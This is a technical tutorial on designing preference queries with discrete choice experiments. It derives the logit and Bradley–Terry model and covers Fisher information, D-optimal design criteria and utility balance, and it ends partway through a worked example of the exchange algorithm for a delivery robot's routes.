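# Designing preference queries with discrete choice experiments: how to learn a reward function from few human comparisons

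## How choices reveal a reward function

In a preference query, a person picks the one they prefer from two or more alternatives, such as product descriptions, routes for a robot or replies from a chatbot. From a series of these choices, a statistician can estimate a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to alternatives people like better. Marketing, transport and health researchers have collected such choices since the 1980s in surveys they call discrete choice experiments. Machine-learning researchers collect them to train robots and language models, and call the method preference-based reinforcement learning or, mostly for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both fields, researchers must choose which alternatives to compare, and that choice affects how many answers they need to estimate the reward function.

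In a typical discrete choice experiment, each respondent chooses one profile from each of several sets (Mao, Kessels and van der Zanden, 2024, *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing*). A profile is a combination of attribute levels, such as a price, a brand and a delivery time, and the choices show how much each attribute adds to a profile's appeal. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a less commercial subject, measuring how 829 people in four countries weigh 11 ethical principles for AI systems, and found privacy, fairness and transparency near the top.

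### Why ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, but for many tasks nobody can write down a reward function. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point to tone, politeness and safety as qualities that no single correct response captures, and note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one. According to *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), preference labels from comparisons also typically cost less than good demonstrations, which can cost up to about twice as much even when a language model writes them.

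However, one comparison gives very little information because it is a single either-or answer. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) points out that conventional preference-based methods need many comparisons for every task. A simulator can produce thousands of candidate routes overnight, and a language model can produce thousands of candidate replies, but a person still has to compare them two at a time.

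One way around this is to have a language model answer the queries. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal dollar budgets. Synthetic data gave high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and did not match it on summarization at any budget tested. One widely used source of human preferences also did much worse than another, even after the usual cleaning. These results strongly support using synthetic labels when a language model can already predict what people like. If the aim is to find out what people like, we still have to ask them, and the results show that this is expensive.

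### Random utility and the logit model

People do not always answer the same question the same way, and two people with similar tastes will sometimes pick differently. Random utility models allow for this by adding a random response error, ε(A), to the reward r(A) of each alternative A. The person picks the alternative with the larger total, r(A) + ε(A).

The error term can be interpreted in two ways. The early psychologists of choice took behaviour itself to be random, while the economist Daniel McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences drew this contrast in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). The interpretation makes no difference to estimation because, as McFadden observed in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), one person whose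 tastes are redrawn for every question is formally equivalent to a series of people drawn from a varied population.

To get choice probabilities, the analyst must assume a distribution for the errors. Normally distributed errors give the probit model, which behaves much like the logit for pairs but has no simple formula for larger sets. The logit model assumes errors from the Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal but is slightly skewed. A standard Gumbel error falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)).

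The derivation for two alternatives is short. Let d = r(A) − r(B), and suppose that A's error happens to equal t. The person then picks A if B's error is below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). To average over t, multiply by the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) and integrate. The product simplifies to e^(−t) exp(−c e^(−t)), with c = 1 + e^(−d). Substituting s = e^(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−cs) from zero to infinity, which is 1/c. So

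P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, applied to the reward difference. When the rewards are equal, the chance of choosing A is one half. A difference of 1 raises it to 0.73, a difference of 2 to 0.88 and a difference of 4 to 0.98. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. For pairs, most machine-learning papers call this the Bradley–Terry model.

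With more alternatives, the probability of choosing A is e^(r(A)) divided by the sum of e^(r(X)) over every alternative X, including A. Kenneth Train's textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), credits McFadden with proving the converse, that if choices follow the logit formula, the unobserved part of utility must have this distribution. The formula therefore assumes independent errors with this distribution, which can make its predictions wrong in larger sets. McFadden gave the example of a bicycle and a pony that people choose equally often. If a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, we would expect half the people to still choose the pony and the rest to split between the bicycles. The logit formula instead predicts that a third will choose each, because it keeps the odds between any two alternatives fixed regardless of what else is available.

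Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, object to that property in reward modelling as well, because it reduces everyone's preferences to one universal utility function. They use a probit model whose errors can be correlated, and prove that an efficient estimator can learn it when people pick the best of three alternatives. Most reward learning still uses the plain logit model with pairwise comparisons.

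### Two fields, one formula

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed random utility in 1927 to explain how people judge pairs of stimuli. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce took the fixed-odds property as an axiom and derived the logit form from it, and in 1960 Jacob Marschak brought both results into economics. McFadden turned them into a practical tool in the early 1970s. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine testing the tool on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before the system opened. Official forecasters expected BART to carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers and predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden added that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

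The BART survey recorded people's actual trips. Questionnaires about invented alternatives came from conjoint analysis, a family of marketing methods with roots in mathematical psychology. Respondents in early conjoint studies ranked or rated whole product profiles. Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined the two lines of work in *Design and Analysis of Simulated Consumer Choice or Allocation Experiments* (1983), which showed how to estimate conjoint-type functions from choices in a controlled experiment.

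Researchers still disagree about how much discrete choice experiments drew on conjoint analysis. *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* (Louviere, Flynn and Carson, 2010) argues that error is an afterthought in conjoint analysis, whereas a choice experiment starts from it. Many researchers use the names interchangeably. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026), for example, treats "choice-based conjoint" and "discrete choice experiment" as synonyms.

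Reward learning arrived at the same formula separately. Its papers usually cite the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) traces the current approach to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, which used comparisons between short fragments of behaviour to learn rewards for complex simulated environments. By then there was already enough work on preference-based reinforcement learning to fill a survey. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the RLHF preference model as a binary logit, and its training loss as the maximum-likelihood fit of a choice model whose alternatives are trajectory segments. Reward learning did not adopt the discrete choice field's work on which questions to ask, and developed its own rules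 instead.

### Features, weights and a delivery robot

To predict rewards for alternatives nobody has compared, both fields describe each alternative by features, the numbers that record its relevant properties, and usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Choice researchers call the features attributes and the weights part-worths. The number of features varies widely. Brauner's survey software allows at most six attributes, because respondents tire quickly beyond that. In a language-model reward model, the features are the network's internal representation of a prompt and a response, and Liu and colleagues list sizes from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3.

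Suppose a delivery robot's routes have two features, speed and distance from pedestrians, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The true weights are w = (1, 2), so people care twice as much about distance as about speed. A person compares two routes, A and B. Subtracting B's features from A's gives the difference vector z, whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The reward difference is w·z, which is the difference in speed plus twice the difference in distance, and the person picks A with probability σ(w·z).

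| Difference vector z | Route A compared with route B | Reward difference | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | much faster, equally far from people | 1 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | equally fast, much farther from people | 2 | 0.88 |
| (1, −1) | much faster, much closer to people | −1 | 0.27 |

The calculation depends only on z, so under this model two comparisons with the same z are equivalent, however different the streets look. In robotics, researchers disagree somewhat about which quantity people compare. They usually assume that people add up the reward along each trajectory, but *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also considers a model in which people judge how close each step comes to optimal behaviour. The example avoids the issue by scoring whole routes.

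The analyst doesn't know the weights and must estimate them from the answers. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. For each answer, let z be the features of the chosen route minus those of the rejected one. The probability of that answer is σ(w·z), and the estimate is the w that maximises the sum of log σ(w·z) over all answers. As Liu and colleagues note, this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. It normally has no intercept, because an intercept would represent a preference for whichever route appears first on the screen.

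Suppose 100 people answer the first query in the table and 73 choose A, and 100 answer the second and 88 choose A. Because the reward difference is the log of the odds, the estimated weight on speed is ln(73/27) = 0.99 and the weight on distance is ln(88/12) = 1.99. We can then predict the answers to the third query without asking it. These estimates vary with the sample. If 68 people had chosen A in the first query, which could easily happen by chance, the estimated speed weight would have been 0.75. Fisher information measures how precisely a set of queries can determine the weights, so we can use it to estimate the size of this error. With very small samples, the method can fail to give a finite estimate. For example, if only ten people answer the first query and all of them choose A, the likelihood keeps rising as the speed weight grows.

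### What choices cannot reveal

The overall level of a reward function is one property that choices cannot reveal, however many people answer. Choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every route leaves them unchanged. Many reward functions therefore fit the same data equally well, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the fit has a unique answer once the analyst fixes the reward of one reference alternative. In language-model training, people compare responses to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt can be shifted by a different constant. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not necessarily mean that the first response is better.

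The missing constant doesn't affect which route is best, but it matters when deciding whether to send the robot out at all. Choice researchers handle this by including the status quo, or "buy nothing", among the alternatives, so that the value of every other option can be measured relative to it.

The derivation above used errors of a standard size. With errors of another size, the choice probability becomes σ(μ w·z), where the scale μ shrinks as the errors grow. Data from one source determine only the product of μ and the weights, so analysts commonly set μ to 1, as Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*. Reward-learning papers often write μ as β and describe it as the person's rationality.

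If a second group chose A with probabilities 0.62, 0.73 and 0.38 in the table's three queries, the fitted weights would be (0.5, 1). These people might care half as much as the first group about both speed and distance, or they might care exactly as much but answer with twice the error. The choices fit both explanations equally well. Louviere and colleagues warn against comparing raw weights between groups or settings, because a larger weight may only reflect more consistent answers.

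Ratios of weights are safer to compare, because the unknown scale multiplies both weights and cancels. In both groups, distance counts twice as much as speed. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) also explains how to estimate the relative scale of two data sources by using one as the reference. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa applied this idea to intercity travel in the Netherlands. If survey answers and real trips reflect the same tastes with different amounts of error, the two sets of weights should be proportional, and their data did not contradict that. Louviere and colleagues, who advocate the method, report that dozens of later tests mostly found the weights to be proportional or close to it.

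The scale of the rewards doesn't affect a robot that always takes the highest-reward route, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how the routes rank. Scale does matter in language-model training, which usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Doubling all the rewards then has the same effect as halving the penalty.

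Response error is also useful because people pick the worse route more often when the gap in reward between the routes is small. How often they choose each route therefore indicates the size of the gap. Someone who made no errors would choose A every time in the first two queries of the table. Those answers would show that the person likes both speed and distance, but not which they like more.

The last blind spot depends on the queries. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only the directions of the weights that affect reward differences. Suppose every query compares route A, which is fast and far from pedestrians, with a route that is slow and close to them, so that z is always (1, 1). About 95% of people choose A, from which the analyst can infer that the two weights add up to 3. But weights of (2, 1) would give the same choice probabilities as the true weights of (1,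 2), so asking more people the same query would not distinguish them. A query with z = (1, −1) would, because A then has a 27% chance of being chosen under the true weights and a 73% chance under the swapped ones.

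## How much information a comparison carries

Before collecting any answers, an analyst can calculate how precisely a planned set of queries will determine the weights. The calculation uses Fisher information, which measures how quickly the likelihood of the answers falls as the weights move away from their best-fitting values. If the likelihood falls steeply, only a narrow range of weights fits the answers, so the estimates are precise.

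### One comparison

Take a comparison with difference vector z, and let p = σ(w·z) be the chance that the person chooses A. Let y be 1 if they choose A and 0 if they choose B. The log-likelihood of the answer is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so differentiating with respect to the weights gives (y − p)z. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)zz′, where zz′ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is z_i times z_j. Fisher information is the expected value of this second derivative with the sign reversed:

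I(z) = p(1 − p)zz′.

The answer y has dropped out, and Rose and Bliemer (2005) point out in *Sample optimality in the design of stated choice experiments* that the same happens in logit models with larger choice sets. The analyst can therefore calculate the information in a query before anyone answers it, using only the features and a guess at the weights.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It is highest, at 0.25, when both choices are equally likely, and approaches zero as the answer becomes predictable. The factor zz′ determines which weights the answer gives information about. For the delivery robot, whose true weights are 1 for speed and 2 for distance from pedestrians, the query (1, 0) gives 0.197 units of information about the speed weight and none about the distance weight. The query (1, −1) has the same p(1 − p), but gives information only about the difference between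 the two weights.

A comparison gives information along only one direction, so estimating d weights requires at least d different difference vectors. *D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (Bu, Majumdar and Yang, 2019) cites this minimum for models with two possible responses. It adds that a design with exactly d distinct queries does best by the D-criterion, defined below, if it uses each one equally often. *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the probit model's information in the same form, as zz′ multiplied by an "intensity" that replaces p(1 − p) and also depends on the reward difference.

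Information from independent answers adds up, so a set of comparisons has the information matrix

M = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_i′.

For larger choice sets, Mao and colleagues give a formula that amounts to the covariance matrix of the features within each set, with each alternative weighted by its probability of being chosen. A third alternative that nobody would choose therefore adds almost no information.

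In large samples, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of M. If 100 people answer the query (1, 0), the information about the speed weight is 19.7, so the standard error of the estimated weight is 1/√19.7, or about 0.23. The estimate's fall from 0.99 to 0.75 when 68 people chose A instead of 73 is therefore a change of about one standard error.

### From a matrix to a single number

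To compare two designs, the analyst has to reduce each matrix to a number. The choice of number is easier to understand by looking at the confidence ellipsoid, the region of weights around the estimate that remain plausible after the answers are collected. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) describe the ellipsoid's axes, which point along the eigenvectors of M and have lengths proportional to one over the square root of the corresponding eigenvalues. The ellipsoid is therefore thinner in directions with more information.

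The D-criterion maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the ellipsoid's volume. Choice researchers usually report it as D-error, the determinant of the covariance matrix raised to the power 1/d, and by convention they calculate it for one respondent who answers each query once. D-error is inversely proportional to the number of respondents, so a design with twice the D-error of another needs twice as many respondents to reach the same precision on this measure.

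The A-criterion minimises the sum of the variances of the estimated weights, which is proportional to the sum of the ellipsoid's squared axis lengths. The E-criterion minimises the longest axis. For a comparison z, the predicted reward difference has variance z′M⁻¹z, which measures how far the ellipsoid extends in the direction of z. The G-criterion minimises the largest of these variances over the candidate comparisons. Scarpa and Rose (2008), in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, describe a V-criterion, which minimises the average instead.

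These criteria can disagree even in a two-query design. For the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), M is diagonal with entries 0.1966 and 0.1050, so its determinant is 0.0206 and the D-error is 1/√0.0206 = 6.96. For the queries (1, −1) and (1, 0), M is 0.1966 times the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). That matrix has determinant 1, so the determinant of M is 0.1966² = 0.0387 and the D-error is 5.09.

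| Measure, one respondent | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) and (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| D-error | 6.96 | 5.09 |
| Variance of the speed weight | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Variance of the distance weight | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| Sum of the two variances (A-criterion) | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| Variance along the longest axis (E-criterion) | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Prediction variance for z = (1, −1) | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| Prediction variance for z = (1, 1) | 14.6 | 25.4 |

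The first design needs 37% more respondents than the second to reach the same D-error. But the second design doesn't estimate either weight more precisely, and its estimate of the distance weight is slightly less precise. Its advantage comes from the correlation of 0.71 between its two estimates. If it overestimates one weight, it probably overestimates the other too, and the errors largely cancel when the robot has to trade speed against distance. The errors add up when one route is better on both, but people's choice is then easy to predict anyway.

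Rose and Bliemer say researchers abandoned the A-criterion because it ignores covariances and because one large variance can dominate the sum. The A-criterion also depends on units, so measuring distance in feet instead of metres can change which design has the lowest sum of variances. The same change multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking by D-error. Rose and Bliemer also acknowledge that minimising D-error can make some variances larger, as the table shows.

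Liu and colleagues prefer the D-criterion for language-model rewards because poor information in any direction could lead the model to rank responses wrongly. That concern seems to me a better argument for the E- or G-criterion, since the D-criterion minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, which can be small even when the ellipsoid is long in one direction.

### The equivalence theorem

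Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a theorem in 1960 that lets an analyst who has found a good design determine whether a better one exists without checking every alternative, which would be impossible for a large candidate pool.

Describe a design by the share of answers it devotes to each candidate, and let M now be the average information per answer. For each candidate z, calculate

v(z) = p(1 − p) z′M⁻¹z.

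For any design, the average of v over its queries, in proportion to their shares, is d, the number of weights, because the average of p(1 − p)zz′ is M and the trace of M⁻¹M is d. Moving a small share of the answers to candidate z changes the log-determinant of M at the rate v(z) − d, so asking any candidate with v(z) above d more often improves the design. If there is no such candidate, no small change helps, and no large change does either, because the log-determinant is a concave function of the shares. A design is therefore D-optimal exactly when v(z) is at most d for every candidate.

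In linear regression the response variance is constant, and v is the prediction variance in units of that constant. The largest value of v is at least its average, d, and a D-optimal design brings it down to d. The design with the smallest confidence ellipsoid for the weights therefore also has the smallest worst-case prediction variance, so D-optimality and G-optimality are equivalent.

In the logit version, v is the variance of the predicted choice probability, divided by the variance of a single answer and multiplied by the number of answers. A D-optimal design minimises the largest value of v, but not necessarily the largest variance of a predicted reward difference.

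Suppose we apply the test to the robot, with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) as the candidate queries. The robot has two weights, so the threshold is 2. If the design splits its answers equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unused query (1, −1) has v = 5.7, so the analyst should add it. If the design instead splits them equally between (1, −1) and (1, 0), the unused query (0, 1) has v = 2.14, which is only slightly above the threshold. The optimal design gives 6% of the answers to (0, 1) and 47% to each of the others. Its determinant is only 0.4% higher than that of the second design, so the second design was good enough in practice.

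Zocchi and Atkinson (1999), in *Optimum experimental designs for multinomial logistic models*, used a general form of the theorem for an experiment on how gamma radiation affects house flies. Flies are easy to breed, but radiation sources are expensive to use, so the experimenters wanted as few doses as possible.

### Why the best design depends on the weights

In linear regression, an analyst can choose the best design without knowing the weights, because the information matrix is the sum of zz′ divided by a constant error variance. By that standard, the two robot designs are equally good, since the sum of zz′ has determinant 1 for both. The 37% difference between them comes entirely from p(1 − p), which depends on w·z and therefore on the weights the analyst is trying to estimate.

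A wrong guess at the weights can give the wrong ranking of designs. If the true weights were (2, 1) instead of (1, 2), both designs would have a D-error of 6.96. With weights of (3, 1), the order would reverse, with a D-error of 10.6 for the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 14.5 for (1, −1) and (1, 0). The query (1, −1) is valuable when speed and distance matter about equally or distance matters somewhat more, because people then find it hard to answer. If speed matters far more, almost everyone picks the faster route, so the answer carries little information.

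Bu and colleagues call a design "locally optimal" if it is optimal for particular assumed weights. Analysts who don't trust a single guess at the weights can instead average the criterion over a prior distribution of them.

For a long time, many researchers avoided the problem by borrowing designs from linear regression. Transport researchers in particular favoured orthogonal designs, in which the levels of different attributes are uncorrelated, because these give low standard errors in linear models. Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues showed in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better* that this benefit does not carry over to logit models, because every term in the variance formulas includes p(1 − p).

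Linear designs are correct in one special case, when all the weights are zero. Every choice is then a coin toss, so p(1 − p) is always 0.25 and the logit information matrix is proportional to the linear one. Graßhoff and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the probit model with independent errors. But zero weights would mean that people don't care about any of the attributes, which is an odd assumption for a survey about those attributes. Rose and Bliemer (2004), in *The Design of Stated Choice Experiments*, call it unjustified for most studies. Scarpa and Rose add that researchers can nearly always predict at least that people dislike higher prices.

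The same shortcut has reappeared in machine learning. According to Liu and colleagues, several recent methods for choosing language-model comparisons maximise the determinant of the sum of zz′ and leave out p(1 − p), so their designs are not guaranteed to be optimal. The omission matters more when the answers are more predictable. At a reward difference of 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.235, close to its maximum of 0.25, and the linear approximation is harmless. At a difference of 4, it is 0.018, and the approximation overstates the information by a factor of 14.

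### Are close calls the most informative?

Because p(1 − p) is largest when p = 1/2, it suggests asking people questions they find hard. Toner and colleagues describe this as conventional advice among transport researchers, who looked for "difficult" choices because they considered them the most informative. In *The Design of Stated Choice Experiments*, Rose and Bliemer describe how Joel Huber and Klaus Zwerina built the idea into a design method in 1996. The method adjusts attribute levels until the alternatives in each query have nearly equal expected reward, a property called utility balance.

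The rule is right if the length of the difference vector z is fixed. The diagonal entries of I(z) add up to p(1 − p) times the squared length of z, so for a given length, the total is greatest when p is 0.5.

Usually, however, the analyst can also make the difference larger. Suppose there is only one weight, w, and the analyst can choose any z. The information is p(1 − p)z². Write u = wz for the reward difference, so that the information is p(1 − p)u²/w². A larger u increases the second factor and reduces the first. The derivative of log p(1 − p) with respect to u is 1 − 2p, and the derivative of log u² is 2/u. At the maximum they add up to zero, which gives

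u(2p − 1) = 2.

The solution is u = 2.40, where p = 0.92.

| Reward difference u | Chance of the likelier choice | p(1 − p) | Information, p(1 − p)u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |

With one weight, the most informative query is one that eleven people in twelve answer the same way. A perfectly balanced query provides no information, because the two alternatives are identical when the difference in their utility, u, is zero.

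Toner and colleagues reached the same figure, ±2.399, by minimising the variance of one weight in a model with two. They also showed that with n answers the t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, cannot exceed about 0.66√n, so at least nine answers are needed to reach the conventional threshold of 1.96. With a reward difference of 1, it would take 20 answers. In a study of motorists' parking choices, their design outperformed a standard orthogonal one, even though the orthogonal design's estimates were much closer to the weights they had assumed.

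These sample sizes are too optimistic. If each person has a 92% chance of choosing A, there is a 46% chance that all nine do, and maximum likelihood then gives no finite estimate. Fisher information describes large samples, and in small ones it is least reliable for the lopsided queries that rank highest by this measure.

The calculation also applies to choosing whom to ask. Liu and colleagues give each annotator a rationality β. The annotator chooses A with probability p = σ(βw·z), and the answer carries information β²p(1 − p)zz′. They prove that a less rational annotator can be more informative. For a given query, the information peaks when β times the reward difference w·z is 2.4. If the reward difference is 4, an annotator with β = 0.6 gives 55% more information than one with β = 1, whose answer is nearly certain. The analyst can use this only after learning each annotator's β.

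### Optimal probabilities with several weights

Most choice experiments have several weights, which makes the best choice probabilities closer to one half than with a single weight. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derived D-optimal designs in which one attribute sets the choice probabilities. For two alternatives, Scarpa and Rose summarise the optimal probabilities as around 0.7 and 0.3, though the exact values depend on the number of attributes.

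We can derive the dependence for a simple case in which differences in d − 1 of the features have a maximum size, while the last feature, such as price, can vary freely. The analyst sets the limited differences to their extremes in a balanced pattern and uses the price to make every reward difference either u or −u. The determinant of M is then proportional to [p(1 − p)]^d u². Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives u(2p − 1) = 2/d.

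| Number of weights d | Best reward difference | Best choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.92 and 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.77 and 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.74 and 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

The trend follows from the exponents, because a larger reward difference improves the estimates in only one direction, while the accompanying fall in p(1 − p) reduces the information in all d directions. The summary probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 fit designs with about six attributes. With dozens of weights, the optimal probabilities would be close to 0.5 but never equal to it.

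Optimal designs of this kind can look strange to respondents. Graßhoff and colleagues show that when one attribute is a quantity and the rest are categories, a D-optimal logit design can include choice sets whose alternatives differ only in the quantity. If the quantity is price, respondents are asked whether they would rather pay more or less for the same product. This question counts as useful under the logit model because response error is assumed to be as large there as anywhere else. Graßhoff and colleagues propose a probit model in which attributes with the same level in both alternatives contribute no error, and find that its optimal designs are more sensible.

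### What perfect balance leaves out

Perfect balance also fails for the more basic reason that it gives no information in the direction of w. If every query has equal expected rewards, then z·w = 0 for every difference vector z. Multiplying the information matrix M by w gives the sum of p(1 − p)z(z·w), which is zero, so M has a determinant of zero however many different queries the analyst asks. If all the weights doubled, every reward difference would still be zero and people would still split evenly.

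For the robot, every perfectly balanced query is a multiple of (1, −0.5). The table compares two such queries with less balanced designs. It reports the measure of balance that Scarpa and Rose use to detect choice sets with a dominant alternative. For pairs, this measure is the average of 4p(1 − p) and ranges from 0% to 100%.

| Queries | Chances of choosing A | Balance | Determinant of M | D-error |
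|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.73, 0.88 | 60% | 0.0206 | 6.96 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 0.4) | 0.27, 0.86 | 64% | 0.0469 | 4.62 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 0) | 0.27, 0.73 | 79% | 0.0387 | 5.09 |
| (1, −0.4) and (1, −0.6) | 0.55, 0.45 | 99% | 0.0025 | 20.2 |
| (1, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.25) | 0.50, 0.50 | 100% | 0 | infinite |

A nearly balanced design is almost as bad as a perfectly balanced one. The design with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 needs about four times as many respondents as the one with 0.27 and 0.73. The best design in the table is one of the less balanced ones. It has the lowest sum of variances, 11.4, so it is also best by the A-criterion.

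Balanced queries do give information about the ratios between weights. An even split on (1, −0.5) indicates that distance matters twice as much as speed, though not how consistently people act on that preference. Transport researchers have often wanted such a ratio, the value of time. In an example that Toner and colleagues reproduce, one option costs 15 pence more and saves 10 minutes, so a traveller who values time at exactly 1.5 pence a minute is indifferent. Researchers can vary this break-even value across questions to find where people switch from the cheaper option to the faster one. If every question had the same break-even value, they would learn only whether people value time at more or less than that amount, and Toner and colleagues point out that researchers could not estimate the model at all.

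## Constructing a fixed set of queries

In most discrete choice experiments, the researchers write the whole questionnaire before anyone answers it. This lets them check every question in advance and send the survey to thousands of people at once. But they must choose the questions using only what they already believe about the weights.

Researchers have far too many possible questionnaires to compare them all. In *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs*, Liu and Tang (2015) count the possibilities for a small study with four attributes at three levels each. There are 81 possible profiles and 85,320 ways to put three of them in a choice set, which gives about 7 × 10^34 possible questionnaires with eight choice sets. Researchers first narrowed the options with rules about what a good questionnaire looks like, and later with computer searches for a low D-error, which is proportional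 to the number of respondents a design needs.

### Four principles that conflict

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, work with four principles:

- Orthogonality: the levels of different attributes are uncorrelated, so the analyst can separate their effects.
- Level balance: every level of an attribute appears equally often.
- Minimal overlap: alternatives in the same choice set share as few levels as possible. If all of them have the same price, the answer gives no direct information about price.
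- Utility balance: the alternatives in a choice set have nearly equal expected reward.

The number of queries can prevent a design from being both orthogonal and level-balanced. If one attribute has two levels and another has three, each of the six combinations of levels must appear equally often, so the number of profiles must be a multiple of six. This is possible with nine pairs, which contain 18 profiles, but not with ten, which contain 20.

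Utility balance causes a more serious conflict. Suppose the delivery robot's routes are either slow or fast, and either close to pedestrians or far from them. Under minimal overlap, the two routes in a query must differ on both features, so the difference vector can only be (1, 1) or (1, −1). Asking one query of each kind satisfies the first three principles. But with true weights of 1 for speed and 2 for distance, 95% of people give the same answer to the first query, because one route is better on both features. If we drop that query to improve the balance, we can no longer separate the two weights. If we replace it with (1, 0), 73% of people choose the faster route, but both routes are the same distance from pedestrians, which violates minimal overlap. This design is still slightly better than the original pair, with a D-error of 5.09 instead of 5.31.

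Huber and Zwerina resolve such conflicts by calculating D-error at the weights they expect, which combines all four principles into a single measure. They improve an existing design in two ways. Relabelling renames an attribute's levels throughout the questionnaire, for example by turning every level 1 into 2, every 2 into 3 and every 3 into 1. This changes which alternatives are attractive without changing the design's pattern. Swapping exchanges the levels of an attribute between two alternatives in the same choice set. For example, if one route is fast and far from pedestrians and the other is slow and close to them, the choice is easy, but swapping their distances creates a trade-off between speed and distance from pedestrians.

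Later researchers stopped requiring some of the principles. *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs* (Sándor and Wedel, 2001) required minimal overlap but not orthogonality or level balance, though its designs were still roughly level-balanced.

### The exchange algorithm

Klaus Zwerina, Joel Huber and Warren Kuhfeld developed a more general search in 1996. *Comparing algorithms and criteria for designing Bayesian conjoint choice experiments* describes it as a version of the modified Fedorov exchange algorithm, an existing method for designing experiments, adapted to the logit model. The software company SAS maintains a program that works in a similar way. The steps are:

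1. List the candidate alternatives, and assume values for the weights.
2. Fill the questionnaire with randomly chosen candidates.
3. Replace the first alternative in the first query with each candidate in turn, calculate the D-error each time, and keep the best.
4. Do the same for every other alternative, and go through the questionnaire again until a complete pass changes nothing.
5. Start again from other random questionnaires and keep the best result.

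We can follow this by hand for the robot. Let speed and distance each take the values 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives nine candidate routes, and suppose we want two queries. With two queries and two weights, the determinant of the information matrix is

p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)²,

where (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) are the difference vectors. The first two factors reward queries with uncertain answers, and the last rewards large differences in different directions. The table shows every replacement that the algorithm makes from one random start.

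| Step | Query 1 | Query 2 | D-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) or (0.5, 0) | 14.5 |
| Replace first route of query 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) or (0.5, 0) | 6.96 |
| Replace second route of query 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) or (0.5, 0) | 6.17 |
| Replace first route of query 2 | (1, 0) or (0, 0.5) | (1, 1) or (0.5, 0) | 6.04 |
| Second pass, second route of query 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 1) or (0.5, 0) | 5.68 |
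| Second pass, second route of query 2 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 1) or (0, 0.5) | 4.64 |

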